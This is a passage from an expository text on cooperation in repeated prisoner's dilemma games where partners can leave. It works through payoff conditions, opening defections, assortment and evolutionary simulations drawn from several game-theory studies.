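If the partner and the third person can see what the player does, each may treat a failure to help as a defection. Let d be the probability that they do, in which case they stop cooperating with the player for good. Helping is then worthwhile when

[h(1 − f) + d(δ + (1 − δ)f)](b − c)/(1 − δ) > a.

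The added term is what a player can expect to lose by refusing to help, either with the present partner or with the replacement. It grows with f, because a player who may soon need the third person has more reason to impress them.

Suppose b is 3, c is 1 and δ is 0.5, so that a partnership is worth 4 points, and suppose helping halves the risk of losing the partner, so that h is 0.25. The most that a player should be willing to pay is then:

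| | No replacement (f = 0) | Even chance of a replacement (f = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees | 1 | 0.5 |
| Others see, and always treat not helping as defection (d = 1) | 3 | 3.5 |
| Others see, but treat it as defection one time in four (d = 0.25) | 1.5 | 1.25 |

Partner choice halves the amount of unobserved help that is worth giving. It increases observed help only if the probability d that others hold a refusal against the player exceeds h/(1 − δ), which is 0.5 here. Helping is always more worthwhile when it is observed, whatever the chance of a replacement.

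Barclay found the same pattern when the third person might be a defector and when a player could repair its reputation after refusing to help. Partner choice does more good if players can have several partners at once, because a new partner then adds to the old one instead of replacing it. The model leaves out partners of unequal quality, but an unusually good partner is hard to replace, so a player who has one should behave much as if f were low.

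There is some evidence that people behave this way. In experiments by Aleta Pleasant and Barclay, participants were less willing to pay anonymously to keep a cooperative partner in the game when a good alternative was available. Barclay also cites a 2025 survey in the United States and Japan, in which people who could change their relationships more easily trusted people in general more but were no more intimate with their friends. He calls this support tentative, and such a survey cannot show that easier exit causes shallower friendships.

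If the model is right, a person can benefit from accepting some things that make it harder to leave, such as a long courtship, a shared home or a legal contract. They give the partner a reason to trust that help will come when nobody is looking. They also weaken the threat to leave, which the moral program depends on for protection against defectors.

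## Defecting and moving on, and why cooperation then starts late

When a cooperator leaves a defector, the defector loses a partner, but this doesn't hurt it if it can find another cooperator in the next round. Defect-and-leave players did badly in the longer computer contests, where they faced a fixed list of rivals and soon ran short of cooperators. Equilibrium analysis is a harder test. Cooperation passes only if no single player could gain by doing something else when everyone cooperates.

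Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara (2009), in *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, applied this test to a model in which leaving is as easy as it can be. They had in mind workers who shirk, quit and find a new employer, and borrowers who default and move to another city. The population is very large. After each round, both partners choose whether to stay, and if either wants to go, both enter the partner pool and play someone new in the next round. Nobody knows anything about a new partner's past. Players also die occasionally and newborns replace them, so a pair that wants to stay together lasts to the next round only with probability δ. (The original uses δ for one player's chance of survival, so a pair lasts with probability δ². The formulas below use the pair's chance.)

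### Why someone has to start by defecting

Suppose that every player cooperates in the first round with a new partner, whatever it does later. A newcomer can then defect in the first round, leave, and do the same to the next partner. Each new partner cooperates, so the newcomer earns T, the highest payoff in the game, in every round. The other players earn only R in the first round of each match, so their average is below T. The population is therefore not in a Nash equilibrium.

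This proof holds for any δ, so longer matches do not help. It also holds however the others respond to a defection, because the defector leaves before they can respond. Tit for Tat, Grim and Out-for-Tat all fail for this reason. Over ten rounds, a player who defects and leaves each round collects 50 points, compared with 14 for a defector who must stay with a Tit for Tat player.

If everyone defects and leaves, the population is in a Nash equilibrium, because every match lasts one round and cooperating in it only lowers a player's payoff. But a few players can invade by defecting in the first round, staying if the partner also stays, and then cooperating. They earn P against the other players, who also earn P, but when two of them meet they earn P once and R from then on. Graser and colleagues point out that this works however low δ is.

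### How many opening defections

One possible remedy against these invaders is for everyone to defect in the first k rounds with a new partner, cooperate from round k + 1, and leave any partner who deviates from this pattern. In the donation game, mutual cooperation gives each player b − c and mutual defection gives 0.

In a settled population, a share 1 − δ of pairs are in their first round, a share δ(1 − δ) are in their second, and so on. A share δ^k have finished the k-round opening, so the average player earns δ^k(b − c) a round.

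The most profitable way to cheat is to go along with the opening, defect in round k + 1 on a partner who has just begun to cooperate, and leave. A match then lasts an average of 1 + δ + … + δ^k = (1 − δ^(k+1))/(1 − δ) rounds. It reaches round k + 1, where the cheat earns b, with probability δ^k. Dividing the expected gain by the expected length gives an average payoff of δ^k × b(1 − δ)/(1 − δ^(k+1)) per round.

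The factor δ^k appears in both averages and cancels, so cheating does not pay if

b − c ≥ b(1 − δ)/(1 − δ^(k+1)).

With no opening defections, the right-hand side is b and the condition always fails, as the proof above showed. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.8, the left-hand side is 2, while the right-hand side is 3 when k is 0 and about 1.67 when k is 1, so a single opening defection is enough. Partners then cooperate in 80 percent of rounds and average 1.6 points, while a cheat averages 1.33.

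Graser and colleagues give the same condition in their supplement, as b/c ≥ (1 − δ^(k+1))/(δ − δ^(k+1)). They also check the other ways of breaking the rule. A player who leaves during the opening never reaches cooperation, and one who cooperates too early gives up c and loses its partner. Defecting later in the match leads to the same condition as defecting in round k + 1. Finally, they prove that where the condition fails for k, any equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy must begin with at least k + 1 defections.

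For general payoffs it is easier to compare what a cheat gains and loses. It gains T − R once. It then goes through k opening rounds with somebody new, earning P in rounds where it could have earned R if it had stayed and the old match had lasted. Cheating therefore does not pay if

(R − P)(δ + δ² + … + δ^k) ≥ T − R.

For very patient players, the sum in brackets is just below k, so k must exceed (T − R)/(R − P). With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 this ratio is exactly 1, so one opening defection is never quite enough and two are needed. The average payoffs per round when δ is 0.9 are:

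| Opening defections | Player who keeps to the rule | Player who defects when cooperation starts, then leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 2.80 | 2.89 |
| 2 | 2.62 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 2.46 | 1.85 |

When matches are shorter, new partners must defect for more rounds before they cooperate. Two opening defections are enough to sustain cooperation if δ is at least 0.62, and three if it is at least 0.55. At 0.5 or below, no number is enough. In general, this limit is (T − R)/(T − P), and Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara note that Grim needs the same δ in the ordinary repeated game. Free leaving thus allows some cooperation in almost all the cases where partners who cannot leave could cooperate, but sometimes very little. At a δ of 0.51, partners need five opening defections and cooperate in only about 3 percent of rounds.

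### Everyone pays for the opening

In an ordinary repeated game, the threat of punishment keeps players cooperating, and if it works nobody has to carry it out. Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2025) stress in *Conventions in Repeated Games with Endogenous Separation* that this changes when a player can escape punishment by leaving. The deterrent must then come at the start of every new match. Innocent players face this deterrent too, because a player cannot tell a new partner who has just cheated someone from one whose last partner died.

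Starting cooperation late lowers payoffs only slightly if matches last. With the usual payoffs and δ at 0.99, two opening defections lower the average payoff from 3 to 2.96. Izquierdo and Izquierdo prove a more general result for symmetric two-player games. As δ approaches 1, stable behaviour can bring an average payoff arbitrarily close to the highest payoff both players can earn together.

For any given δ, the average payoff also has a ceiling. Players gain by cheating unless starting again lowers their total payoff by at least (T − R)/δ, and a share 1 − δ of pairs must start again each round. The average payoff therefore cannot exceed R − (1 − δ)(T − R)/δ, which is 2.78 with the usual payoffs and δ at 0.9. Two opening defections give only 2.62, because players cannot defect for a fraction of a round. The economist Jan Eeckhout showed in 2006 that players could do better with a signal that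 lets some new pairs cooperate at once. One signal he considered was skin colour, so a population could gain on average from a convention that treats people differently by race.

The remedy creates a difficulty for Vanberg and Congleton, whose moral program never defects. In a population that opens with defections, a player using it cooperates with each new partner, earns nothing, and leaves at once, so it never gets to the cooperation that everyone else reaches after two rounds.

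Partners could make the start of a match less rewarding without defecting on each other. If they can sit out rounds together for an outside payoff of 2, three such rounds are enough to deter defection when δ is 0.9. A player then averages 2.73, compared with 2.64 for one who defects in the fourth round and leaves. In a 1997 model by Lorne Carmichael and Bentley MacLeod, new partners exchange gifts, which Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara say have the same function as opening defections. A long courtship can work the same way. A player that refuses to cheat can accept any of these openings, so the equilibrium result rules out trusting everyone immediately but doesn't require anyone to exploit a partner.

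### Populations that start at different times

The proof rules out only populations in which everyone cooperates from the first round. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara found stable mixtures in which most players cooperate from the start. In their example, T, R, P and S are 60, 55, 0 and −1, and a pair lasts about ten rounds on average if neither player chooses to leave. Early starters cooperate from the first round and leave any partner who defects. Late starters defect in the first round and cooperate from the second if their partner also defected. When an early starter meets a late starter, the late starter earns 60, the early starter loses 1, and they part.

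The two types earn the same, about 54.4 a round, when nearly nine in ten players in the partner pool are early starters. Above that share, late starters find more victims and earn more, so their share recovers, while slightly below it early starters earn more. But if early starters fall below about half, the population ends up with only late starters, who average 49.6 a round.

The late starters deter players from defecting and leaving. A player who does this to everyone earns 60 from each early starter but nothing from the one partner in ten who also defects, for an average of about 53.8, slightly less than the others earn. The risk of meeting a late starter makes a cooperative partner worth keeping, and most pairs can cooperate without an opening phase of defection.

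The temptation to defect in this example is small, since T is only 5 above R. With the usual payoffs, a mixture can still shorten the opening. If δ is 0.95, about 91 percent of the pool can open with one defection while the rest open with two. Players then average 2.88, compared with 2.81 if everyone opens with two. A single opening defection would not be stable if everyone used it. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara also found that populations with openings of every length do better still, because more players must start cooperating at the earliest point to balance the additional exploiters. Fujiwara-Greve, Okuno-Fujiwara and Suzuki studied a version where players choose how much to cooperate in *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Games with Social Norms* (2010). They found a stable mixture of cooperators and short-sighted defectors that is as efficient as the incentives allow.

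It is less clear that populations would stay in such mixtures. Izquierdo and Izquierdo point out that the 2009 definition of stability does not guarantee that a population will stay near its equilibrium under the replicator dynamic. Under their own definition, which does guarantee this, uniform populations with a long enough opening are stable.

### Games that restart after a deviation

*Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Berker and Conitzer, 2024) studies the same problem as a game in which players follow an agreed sequence of moves and start again with someone else if their partner departs from it. The best sequence for everyone has an opening with low payoffs, called a hazing period, followed by one payoff repeated forever. In the prisoner's dilemma, the formula above gives the length of the opening. In games with many possible moves, finding the best sequence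 is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly, although Berker and Conitzer's algorithm is fast in practice. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2025) extends the analysis to partners who follow different sequences, which can raise the payoffs of both.

A population may never adopt an optimal sequence. In *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) studied which sequences spread when players copy those who earn more. Each player plays a sequence of m moves and then keeps repeating the last one. Whenever two players' moves differ, both restart their sequences.

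For very patient players with the usual payoffs, a sequence that ends in cooperation is stable if and only if it begins with at least two defections. The moves in between can be anything. There are 16 such sequences of seven moves, and always defecting is also stable. One of the 16 alternates between defecting and cooperating before it settles into cooperation, which wastes payoff but gives nobody a reason to deviate.

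Longer sequences make universal defection less likely. With three moves, always defecting takes over only if it starts out more than twice as common as the sequence of two defections followed by cooperation. If the starting shares of all eight sequences are random, always defecting takes over one time in three. With seven moves, it does so at most one time in eleven. These odds apply only to populations that start with every sequence present, since a population of only defectors stays that way.

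The populations that reach cooperation tend to get there by a longer opening than they need. Russell and colleagues ran 100,000 simulated starting mixtures of seven-move sequences and found that the sequences with longer openings usually attracted the most populations. Comparing two and three opening defections, with δ at 0.95, shows why. The average payoffs per round are:

| | Partner opens with two | Partner opens with three |
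|---|---|---|
| Player opens with two | 2.81 | 0.68 |
| Player opens with three | 2.27 | 2.71 |

Players with the shorter opening earn slightly more with each other, but they do very badly against anyone who defects for one more round and takes 5 points just as they begin to cooperate. They take over only if they start with more than about 79 percent of the population. As m grows and the sequences get longer, more rivals still defect when the best sequence starts to cooperate, so fewer starting populations evolve toward it.

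Two features of the model probably exaggerate this tendency. First, a mismatched pair restarts together, so the player with the longer opening exploits the same partner repeatedly. If the two parted and drew new partners from the pool, the shorter opening would need about 69 percent of the population, still a large share. Second, the players only follow fixed sequences, so they cannot respond to a partner who offers to cooperate early.

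More flexible players could shorten an opening that has more defections than necessary. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.8, players who defect twice before cooperating average 1.28. Graser and colleagues describe how a population can leave such an equilibrium in two steps. First, players who would respond to early cooperation can become common by chance, because they earn the same as everyone else as long as nobody cooperates early. Then a player who cooperates from the first round, and puts up with one defection, averages 1.4 and spreads. This fails against players who defect only once at the start, because they already average 1.6. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara reach a similar conclusion for players who can talk before they play. Newcomers could greet each other with a new word and agree to a shorter opening, which would leave only the shortest opening that can sustain itself.

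Pairs can also restart by accident. Russell and colleagues show that if a pair goes back to the beginning with probability ε even when both players have kept to the sequence, patient players can sustain cooperation only if ε < (R − P)/(T − P), which is one half with the usual payoffs. Like a lower δ, accidental restarts weaken the incentive to cooperate because players have less to lose by defecting.

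### Waiting, scarcity and records

Partners need to start by defecting only because a player who cheats and leaves can immediately find a new partner who doesn't know about it. If that player might have to wait for a new partner, the wait itself can deter cheating. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara compare this with a 1984 theory by the economists Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz, in which the risk of unemployment keeps workers from shirking.

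Let u be the chance of going without a partner in any round spent in the pool, with an outside payoff O in that round. Suppose that everyone cooperates from the first round and leaves defectors. A player who defects gains T − R now and loses R − O in each round of waiting that it would otherwise have spent with its partner. This adds up to an expected loss of δu(R − O)/(1 − δu), so cheating does not pay if

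δu ≥ (T − R)/(T − O).

With the usual payoffs, O at 1 and δ at 0.9, u must be at least 0.56, an average wait of one and a quarter rounds. At that level the average payoff reaches the ceiling of 2.78. Deducting about 2.2 points for each new match would have the same effect. Both deterrents also hurt innocent players, including anyone who has just left a defector, so leaving protects players less against exploitation.

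In a small population, defectors may have to wait for a new partner even if nobody planned it that way. Suppose twenty players are in ten pairs, with δ at 0.99. If a defector leaves and its old partner refuses to play with it again, it has to wait until one of the other nine pairs breaks up, which happens in about one round in twelve. That wait is more than long enough to make everyone cooperate from the first round. In a population of millions, some pairs are always breaking up, so the defector doesn't have to wait.

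Shared records can deter defectors without lowering cooperators' payoffs. Suppose each new partner learns of a past defection with probability p and then refuses to play, so the defector gets O for that round. Defect-and-leave then earns (1 − p)T + pO on average, which is no more than R if p ≥ (T − R)/(T − O). With the usual payoffs and O = 1, half of new partners must find out. Cooperators can then cooperate from the first round and earn the full 3 points.

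In practice, a record may be incomplete or may count against someone unfairly. In *Observations on Cooperation* (2020), players see a limited signal about a partner's past. In one equilibrium, a player who sees a single defection sometimes defects, and a player who sees two or more always does. Defecting after seeing a single defection brings an immediate gain, but later partners may see it and defect in response. Players defect in this case with a probability that makes the gain equal to the loss.

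Even a record that nobody can check may shorten the opening. In *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters*, Fujiwara-Greve, Okuno-Fujiwara and Suzuki (2008) let players write a letter for a partner with whom they have reached the cooperative stage. New partners cannot verify its contents, but having a letter is enough to make the opening shorter. This is plausible because somebody who has just cheated a partner is unlikely to get a letter, so having one suggests that the holder once got through an opening and parted on good terms.

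### When everyone knows the last round

All these deterrents work by threatening a player's future payoffs, so they fail if the players know when the game will end. Cooperation then unravels from the last round backwards, and defecting at the start cannot help because no cooperation follows. Mor and Rosenschein proved that changing partners does not help fully rational players in this case either.

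Mor and Rosenschein get around this by assuming that players can't calculate everything. Working out the best reply to a changing population takes time and knowledge that players may not have, so they might instead choose the strategy with the best guaranteed result. Out-for-Tat guarantees NR points over N rounds, less a constant that came to 12 points in the earlier example. Mor and Rosenschein also argue that no strategy can earn more than NR plus a constant, because partners leave anyone who defects. Out-for-Tat would secure at least 288 points over 100 rounds, where NR is 300, and 2,988 over 1,000 rounds, where NR is 3,000, so a cleverer strategy could gain little more.

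But the guarantee holds only if enough new partners cooperate from the first round, which is hard to sustain when players can replace partners immediately. Mor and Rosenschein recognise that if the wait for a new partner is too short, players gain by defecting and the chance of meeting a cooperator falls to zero. Their result therefore supports Out-for-Tat where finding a partner takes time. Where it takes no time, a player who insists on cooperation in the first round may never find a partner who offers it, even in a population that cooperates most of the time.

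Mor and Rosenschein also recommend that software agents trading information split what they send into small packets and look for another partner as soon as a packet fails to arrive. Smaller packets reduce the loss from the remedy of opening with defections, but they don't make defect-and-leave unprofitable, because it still earns T for every packet while cooperators earn R. Suppose that partners who used to exchange one large packet a round, with δ at 0.9, now exchange ten small ones in the same time. The chance that a pair lasts from one packet to the next rises to about 0.99. With two opening defections, each player now loses two small packets instead of two large ones, and the average payoff per packet rises from 2.62 to 2.96 on the same scale.

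## How leaving sorts cooperators from defectors

A population in which most players cooperate with strangers from the first round and a minority always defects can last, because leaving changes who plays with whom. A population in which everyone cooperates with strangers from the first round cannot be an equilibrium.

Two cooperators who meet have no reason to part, so they keep playing together until something outside the game separates them. A defector loses its partner after one round, so defectors return to the partner pool every round while most cooperators stay paired with each other. Anyone drawing a new partner is therefore much more likely to get a defector than the share of defectors in the population would suggest. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo (2014), in *Leave and let leave*, compare this with Gresham's law, the observation that people spend worn banknotes and keep good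 ones, so mostly bad money circulates.

This is a form of assortment, meaning that cooperators meet cooperators more often than defectors do. Biologists usually explain assortment by family ties or by offspring settling near their parents. Here the sorting comes entirely from decisions to stay or leave. The players are unrelated, and those in the pool can't choose their partners and know nothing about them.

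### Counting the pairs

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation*, calculated how far this sorting goes in the donation game. In their model, each player either always cooperates or always defects, and both types leave a partner who defects. A cooperating pair also breaks up by chance after each round with probability ρ = 1 − δ. Players without partners then pair up at random.

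Suppose that b is 3, c is 1 and ρ is 1/6, that half the players are cooperators, and that everyone starts without a partner. In the first round, a quarter of the pairs contain two cooperators, half are mixed and a quarter contain two defectors. Afterwards all the mixed and defecting pairs split up, but only a sixth of the cooperating pairs do. The pool of unpaired players now holds about 29 cooperators for every 50 defectors, so the chance of drawing a cooperator has fallen from 50 to 37 percent. After a few more rounds, that chance settles at 29 percent. By then cooperators meet another cooperator in 71 percent of their rounds, while defectors meet one in 29 percent of theirs.

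The same count works for any mixture. Let x be the share of players who are cooperators, and let y be the share who are cooperators paired with a defector. Defectors paired with a cooperator then also make up a share y. The remaining players are a share x − y of cooperators paired with each other and a share 1 − x − y of defectors paired with each other. Mixed pairs make up 2y of all pairs.

After each round, the pool takes in the cooperators who have just met a defector, the cooperators whom chance has separated, and all the defectors:

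cooperators in the pool = y + ρ(x − y)

defectors in the pool = 1 − x

Since players in the pool pair up at random, the share of cooperators who draw a defector is the product of these two numbers divided by their sum. No mixed pair survives a round, so all the mixed pairs in the next round are new ones. The numbers have settled when the new share equals the old one:

y = [y + ρ(x − y)](1 − x) / [y + ρ(x − y) + 1 − x]

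Multiplying out and cancelling gives

ρy + (1 − ρ)y² = ρx(1 − x).

If ρ is 1, every pair splits after every round and y = x(1 − x), as in ordinary random pairing. Smaller values of ρ give fewer mixed pairs.

A cooperator pays c in every round and receives b in the share (x − y)/x of rounds in which its partner cooperates. A defector receives b in a share y/(1 − x) of its rounds and pays nothing. Cooperators therefore earn more if

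(x − y)/x − y/(1 − x) > c/b.

The left-hand side is the assortment. In Alger and Weibull's model, people cooperate with a stranger in a single round only if the strength of their moral motive passes the same threshold, c/b.

The two types earn the same when y = x(1 − x)(b − c)/b. Putting this into the pair count gives

x(1 − x) = ρbc / [(1 − ρ)(b − c)²].

The product x(1 − x) is largest when the population is evenly split, and then it is 1/4. The equation therefore has no solution if the right-hand side is above 1/4, which happens when ρ exceeds (b − c)²/(b + c)². If ρ equals this value, the only balance is an even split, and it is unstable. Cooperation can persist only if

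ρ < (b − c)²/(b + c)².

When b is three times c, ρ must be below 1/4, so a cooperating pair has to last more than four rounds on average. The pair has to last more than nine rounds when b is twice c, and a little over two when b is five times c. These requirements are stricter than in the ordinary repeated game, where players cannot leave. In that game, when b is three times c, Tit for Tat can resist defectors if matches last just over one and a half rounds on average.

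### Two balance points

When ρ is 1/6, the formula gives x(1 − x) = 0.15, which has two solutions, 18 percent and 82 percent cooperators. The next table shows what happens at and near these points once the pairs have settled.

| Share of cooperators | Cooperator meets a cooperator | Defector meets a cooperator | Cooperator earns | Defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 7% | −0.02 | 0.22 |
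| 18% | 46% | 12% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 71% | 29% | 1.13 | 0.87 |
| 82% | 88% | 54% | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| 95% | 96% | 79% | 1.87 | 2.38 |

When cooperators make up less than 18 percent of the population, they lose too often before they find each other, and they die out. Between 18 and 82 percent, they earn more than defectors and become more common. Above 82 percent, defectors earn more, so the share of cooperators falls. The population is therefore stable at 82 percent cooperators or with only defectors, and 18 percent is the tipping point between the two.

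At the stable point, 72 percent of pairs contain two cooperators, 20 percent are mixed and 8 percent contain two defectors. Defectors are 18 percent of the population but 46 percent of the pool. If nobody could leave, a cooperator in the same population would face a defector in 18 percent of its rounds. Leaving cuts this to 12 percent, and it cuts a defector's chance of facing a cooperator by more, from 82 to 54 percent. Zhang and colleagues built the model to explain a laboratory experiment, in which people cooperated less often than the model predicts.

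### Why some defectors always remain

Sorting protects cooperators only when defectors make up enough of the pool of unmatched players. When defectors are very rare, almost everyone in the pool is a cooperator whose last match ended by chance. A lone defector finds a new cooperator in nearly every round and earns close to b, while the cooperators earn b − c. Defectors therefore spread when they are rare, until they are common enough to be matched with each other often.

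Longer matches reduce the number of defectors but never remove them. If ρ is 1/100, fewer than 1 percent of players defect at the stable point, and the average payoff is 1.98, close to the 2 points from full cooperation. Yet defectors make up 34 percent of the pool. As ρ approaches zero, their share of the pool approaches c/b, a third in this example. It cannot go lower, because a defector earns b times the share of cooperators in the pool. If that share were above (b − c)/b, a defector would earn more than b − c, the payoff from cooperating with the same partner forever.

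The cooperators in this model follow Vanberg and Congleton's moral program, and in the stable mixture they earn exactly as much as the defectors. Leaving thus lets a player who never defects do as well as anyone else, but it gives no long-run advantage over the defectors, because any advantage would lead more players to adopt the program.

Zhang and colleagues also found that players who always make the same move in the game cannot disrupt the mixture by using a different rule for leaving. Staying with a defector or leaving a cooperator only lowers a player's chance of having a cooperating partner in the next round.

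Izquierdo and colleagues point out that defectors in the mixture can be invaded by late starters, who defect in the first round and cooperate afterwards only if their partner defected too. A late starter does as well as a defector against everyone else, and better when it meets another late starter. With b at 3, c at 1 and ρ at 1/6, late starters would then displace the original cooperators too. Every partnership would begin with one round of defection, and the average payoff would rise slightly, from 1.63 to 1.67. The mixture therefore shows what leaving can achieve among simple players, but it is not stable when players can use any strategy.

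### How long players live

Zhang and colleagues' model requires all players to leave defectors. Izquierdo and colleagues instead let evolution determine whether players leave. They noted that earlier studies had always combined leaving with other mechanisms that help cooperation, such as Tit for Tat or movement through space, so the effect of leaving by itself was unclear. In their own earlier model, players could respond to a defection by defecting or by leaving. Out-for-Tat players and defectors coexisted there too, and Tit for Tat kept only a small share of the population.

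In the simpler 2014 model, a player's strategy has three parts: a fixed move, whether to stay or leave after the partner cooperates, and whether to stay or leave after the partner defects. This gives eight strategies. Each player survives a round with a fixed probability, and a pair ends if either member dies. Newborns replace the dead and copy the strategies of players who earn more, except for a small proportion who get a random strategy. The payoffs T, R, P and S were 4, 3, 1 and 0, which is the donation game above with one point added to every payoff.

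The outcome depended mainly on how many rounds a player could expect to live. Izquierdo and colleagues simulated populations of 400 players in which one newborn in twenty got a random strategy. For each expected lifetime, they ran eight populations, each starting with all its players using the same strategy, a different one of the eight for each population. At an expected lifetime of 5 rounds, all eight populations ended up with almost no cooperation. At 50 rounds, all eight reached a high level of cooperation. At 20 rounds, populations settled into one state or the other and sometimes switched between them.

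One of the long-lived populations began with players who always cooperate and never leave. Defectors invaded first, especially those who stay with a cooperator and leave other defectors, since they can exploit the same partner for as long as it lives. The original cooperators died off, and the defectors had few players left to exploit. Out-for-Tat players then became the majority, because they lost little to each defector and settled into long matches with each other. Defectors remained as a minority in the final population.

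A longer life helps cooperators more than defectors because it lengthens only the matches that nobody wants to end. A defector who lives for 50 rounds still loses each Out-for-Tat partner after one. The critical lifetime follows from the pair count. For general payoffs, Izquierdo and colleagues' formula implies that cooperation can persist only if the chance that a pair survives a round satisfies

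δ > [√((R − S)(P − S)) + √((T − R)(T − P))]² / (T − S)².

In the donation game this reduces to Zhang and colleagues' threshold. With the payoffs used in the simulations, δ must be above 3/4, so a player must live at least seven and a half rounds on average. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, δ must be above 0.83, so a pair must last about six rounds on average. If δ is 0.9, the stable mixture has 76 percent cooperators and an average payoff of 2.61, almost the same as the 2.62 earned by a population that opens every match with two defections.

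Whether cooperation can start from nothing is a separate matter, because a population of defectors is stable as long as newcomers are rare. Random newborns can push the number of Out-for-Tat players past the tipping point, and how often this happens depends on how many there are. Izquierdo and colleagues calculated how long players must live for a large population to reach cooperation from any starting point:

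| Newborns who get a random strategy | Lifetime for cooperation to persist | Lifetime to reach it from any start |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 rounds | 38 rounds |
| 1% | 8 rounds | 182 rounds |
| 0.1% | 8 rounds | over 1,000 rounds |

As random newborns become rarer, the lifetime needed to keep cooperation going hardly changes, but the lifetime needed to establish it grows enormously. Their conclusion that a long enough life is sufficient for cooperation to emerge therefore relies on a steady supply of players trying something new. That supply also reduces cooperation. At a lifetime of 20 rounds, pairs of cooperators would make up 86 percent of all pairs if random newborns were extremely rare, but they made up 68 percent when one newborn in twenty was random.

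Izquierdo and colleagues also tried a version in which players may have to wait for a new partner and receive an outside payoff in the meantime. Cooperation did not fall. Defectors lose their partners far more often than cooperators do, so they spend more of their time waiting.

### Letting any strategy compete

Each of the eight strategies makes the same move in every round, so no player can retaliate, or cooperate after defecting in the first round. Izquierdo and colleagues proved that if strategies can be of any complexity and players live long enough, no mixture of finitely many strategies is permanently safe from invasion. A series of mutants that each do as well as the residents can always create conditions in which another mutant does better. The population then keeps moving from one state to another indefinitely, so the useful question is how much it cooperates on average.

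Graser and colleagues ran simulations in which each strategy was a finite state automaton, a machine that is always in one of several states. Each state prescribes a move, and the partner's move determines the next state. Out-for-Tat needs only two states. It cooperates in the first until the partner defects, then moves to the second and leaves. Every automaton returns to its first state when it meets a new partner. Mutations can produce any automaton in a finite number of steps, and automata can approximate any strategy arbitrarily closely, so the researchers did not have to choose which strategies would compete.

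A population of 100 players played a donation game with c = 1 and reproduced according to their payoffs, with about one mutation for every 250 reproductions. Graser and colleagues varied b from 1 to 6 and δ from 0.01 to 0.95, and ran every combination twice, once with states that allow a player to leave and once without.

Cooperation was at least as high with leaving as without it at every combination, and averaged over the whole range it was 42 percent higher in relative terms. At the best combination, players who could leave cooperated in 78.5 percent of moves. Graser and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact 42 percent, because it depends on the highest value of b they tested. The difference would have been larger if b had only gone up to 5, and a bit smaller if it had gone up to 7. The direction of the effect is more reliable, since it also appeared when they changed how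 mutations worked.

Most populations in these simulations alternated between universal defection and some form of cooperation, with or without the option to leave. Graser and colleagues found that the option to leave raised average cooperation by making the cooperative periods longer and the defecting periods shorter.

### Punishing by leaving and punishing by defecting

To see why cooperation lasts longer, Graser and colleagues compared two strategies that differ only in how they punish. Both defect in the first round with a new partner and then cooperate. If the partner defects after the first round, one strategy leaves, and the other stays and defects for the rest of the match, as Grim does.

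When constant defectors are rare, staying and defecting punishes them more than leaving does. If the partner stays, the defector exploits it once, in the second round, and then earns nothing until chance ends the match. If the partner leaves, the defector can do the same to somebody else. With b at 3, c at 1 and δ at 0.8, a rare defector averages 0.48 a round among players who stay and defect, and 1.33 among players who leave. Residents earn 1.6 in either population, so both resist a few defectors, but the leavers have a much smaller margin. Leavers also need longer matches to resist defectors: with these values of b and c, δ must be above 1/2, whereas 1/3 is enough for players who stay and defect if nobody can leave.

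The comparison changes when defectors are common:

| Share who punish | Those who punish by defecting earn | Defector earns among them | Those who punish by leaving earn | Defector earns among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | 1.60 | 0.48 | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| Half | 0.72 | 0.24 | 1.06 | 0.35 |
| One in ten | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

A player who stays with a defector to punish it earns nothing for the rest of the match, while one who leaves can use the time to find and keep a cooperator. As a result, players who punish by leaving can outcompete constant defectors from a starting share of about 5 percent, while those who punish by defecting need 12.5 percent. With these numbers, the main effect of assortment is to raise what the leavers earn, since defectors still do better among leavers than among players who stay to punish them. Graser and colleagues instead stress that assortment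 holds down what the defectors earn.

A lone defector can usually bring down a cooperative population only after drift has made tolerant players, who never punish, common enough to exploit. The choice between the two kinds of punishment matters if the defector arrives while tolerant players are still spreading, but not once they have replaced everyone else.

Here too, leavers look weaker at first. With the same numbers, a rare defector earns more than the residents once 11 percent of them are tolerant if the others punish by leaving, but only once 58 percent are tolerant if the others punish by defecting. Yet defectors who start to spread among leavers often fail to take over. The tolerant players stay with them and lose heavily, while the leavers find each other, so selection removes the tolerant players first and leaves the defectors with no one to exploit. Graser and colleagues calculated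 that defectors take over from fewer starting mixtures when the residents punish by leaving, and that the populations that recover have fewer tolerant players left. In a smaller simulation of 40 players with these four strategies, the population spent more time with leavers than with players who punish by defecting as mutations became more frequent, until mutation swamped selection.

Graser and colleagues also let the two kinds of punisher compete directly in a population where players can leave. After a defection, the player who stays earns 0 a round until the match ends, while the player who leaves gets the average payoff of a new match. Leaving is therefore better whenever that average is above 0. With b at 3, c at 1 and δ at 0.8, this is true unless more than ten in every eleven players in the pool are constant defectors. In that case leavers average less than 0, and since constant defectors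 never earn less than 0, cooperation is already losing. Graser and colleagues proved that for every b and δ, and for longer openings too, players who punish by leaving outperform those who punish by defecting wherever cooperation is on its way to winning.

These results assume that nobody defects by mistake. A player who leaves after an accidental defection loses a good partner and has to go through another opening defection, so mistakes could reduce the advantage. Graser and colleagues cite a result that very rare errors have very little effect on which strategies evolve, but it does not cover common errors.

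### A second way out of universal defection

Leaving also shortens the periods when nobody cooperates. If players cannot leave, a population of constant defectors can return to cooperation by the same two steps that can shorten a long opening. First, players who would return cooperation become common by chance. Then a Tit for Tat player who cooperates first can invade. This works only if δ is above c/b, so that matches last long enough to make up for the loss from cooperating first.

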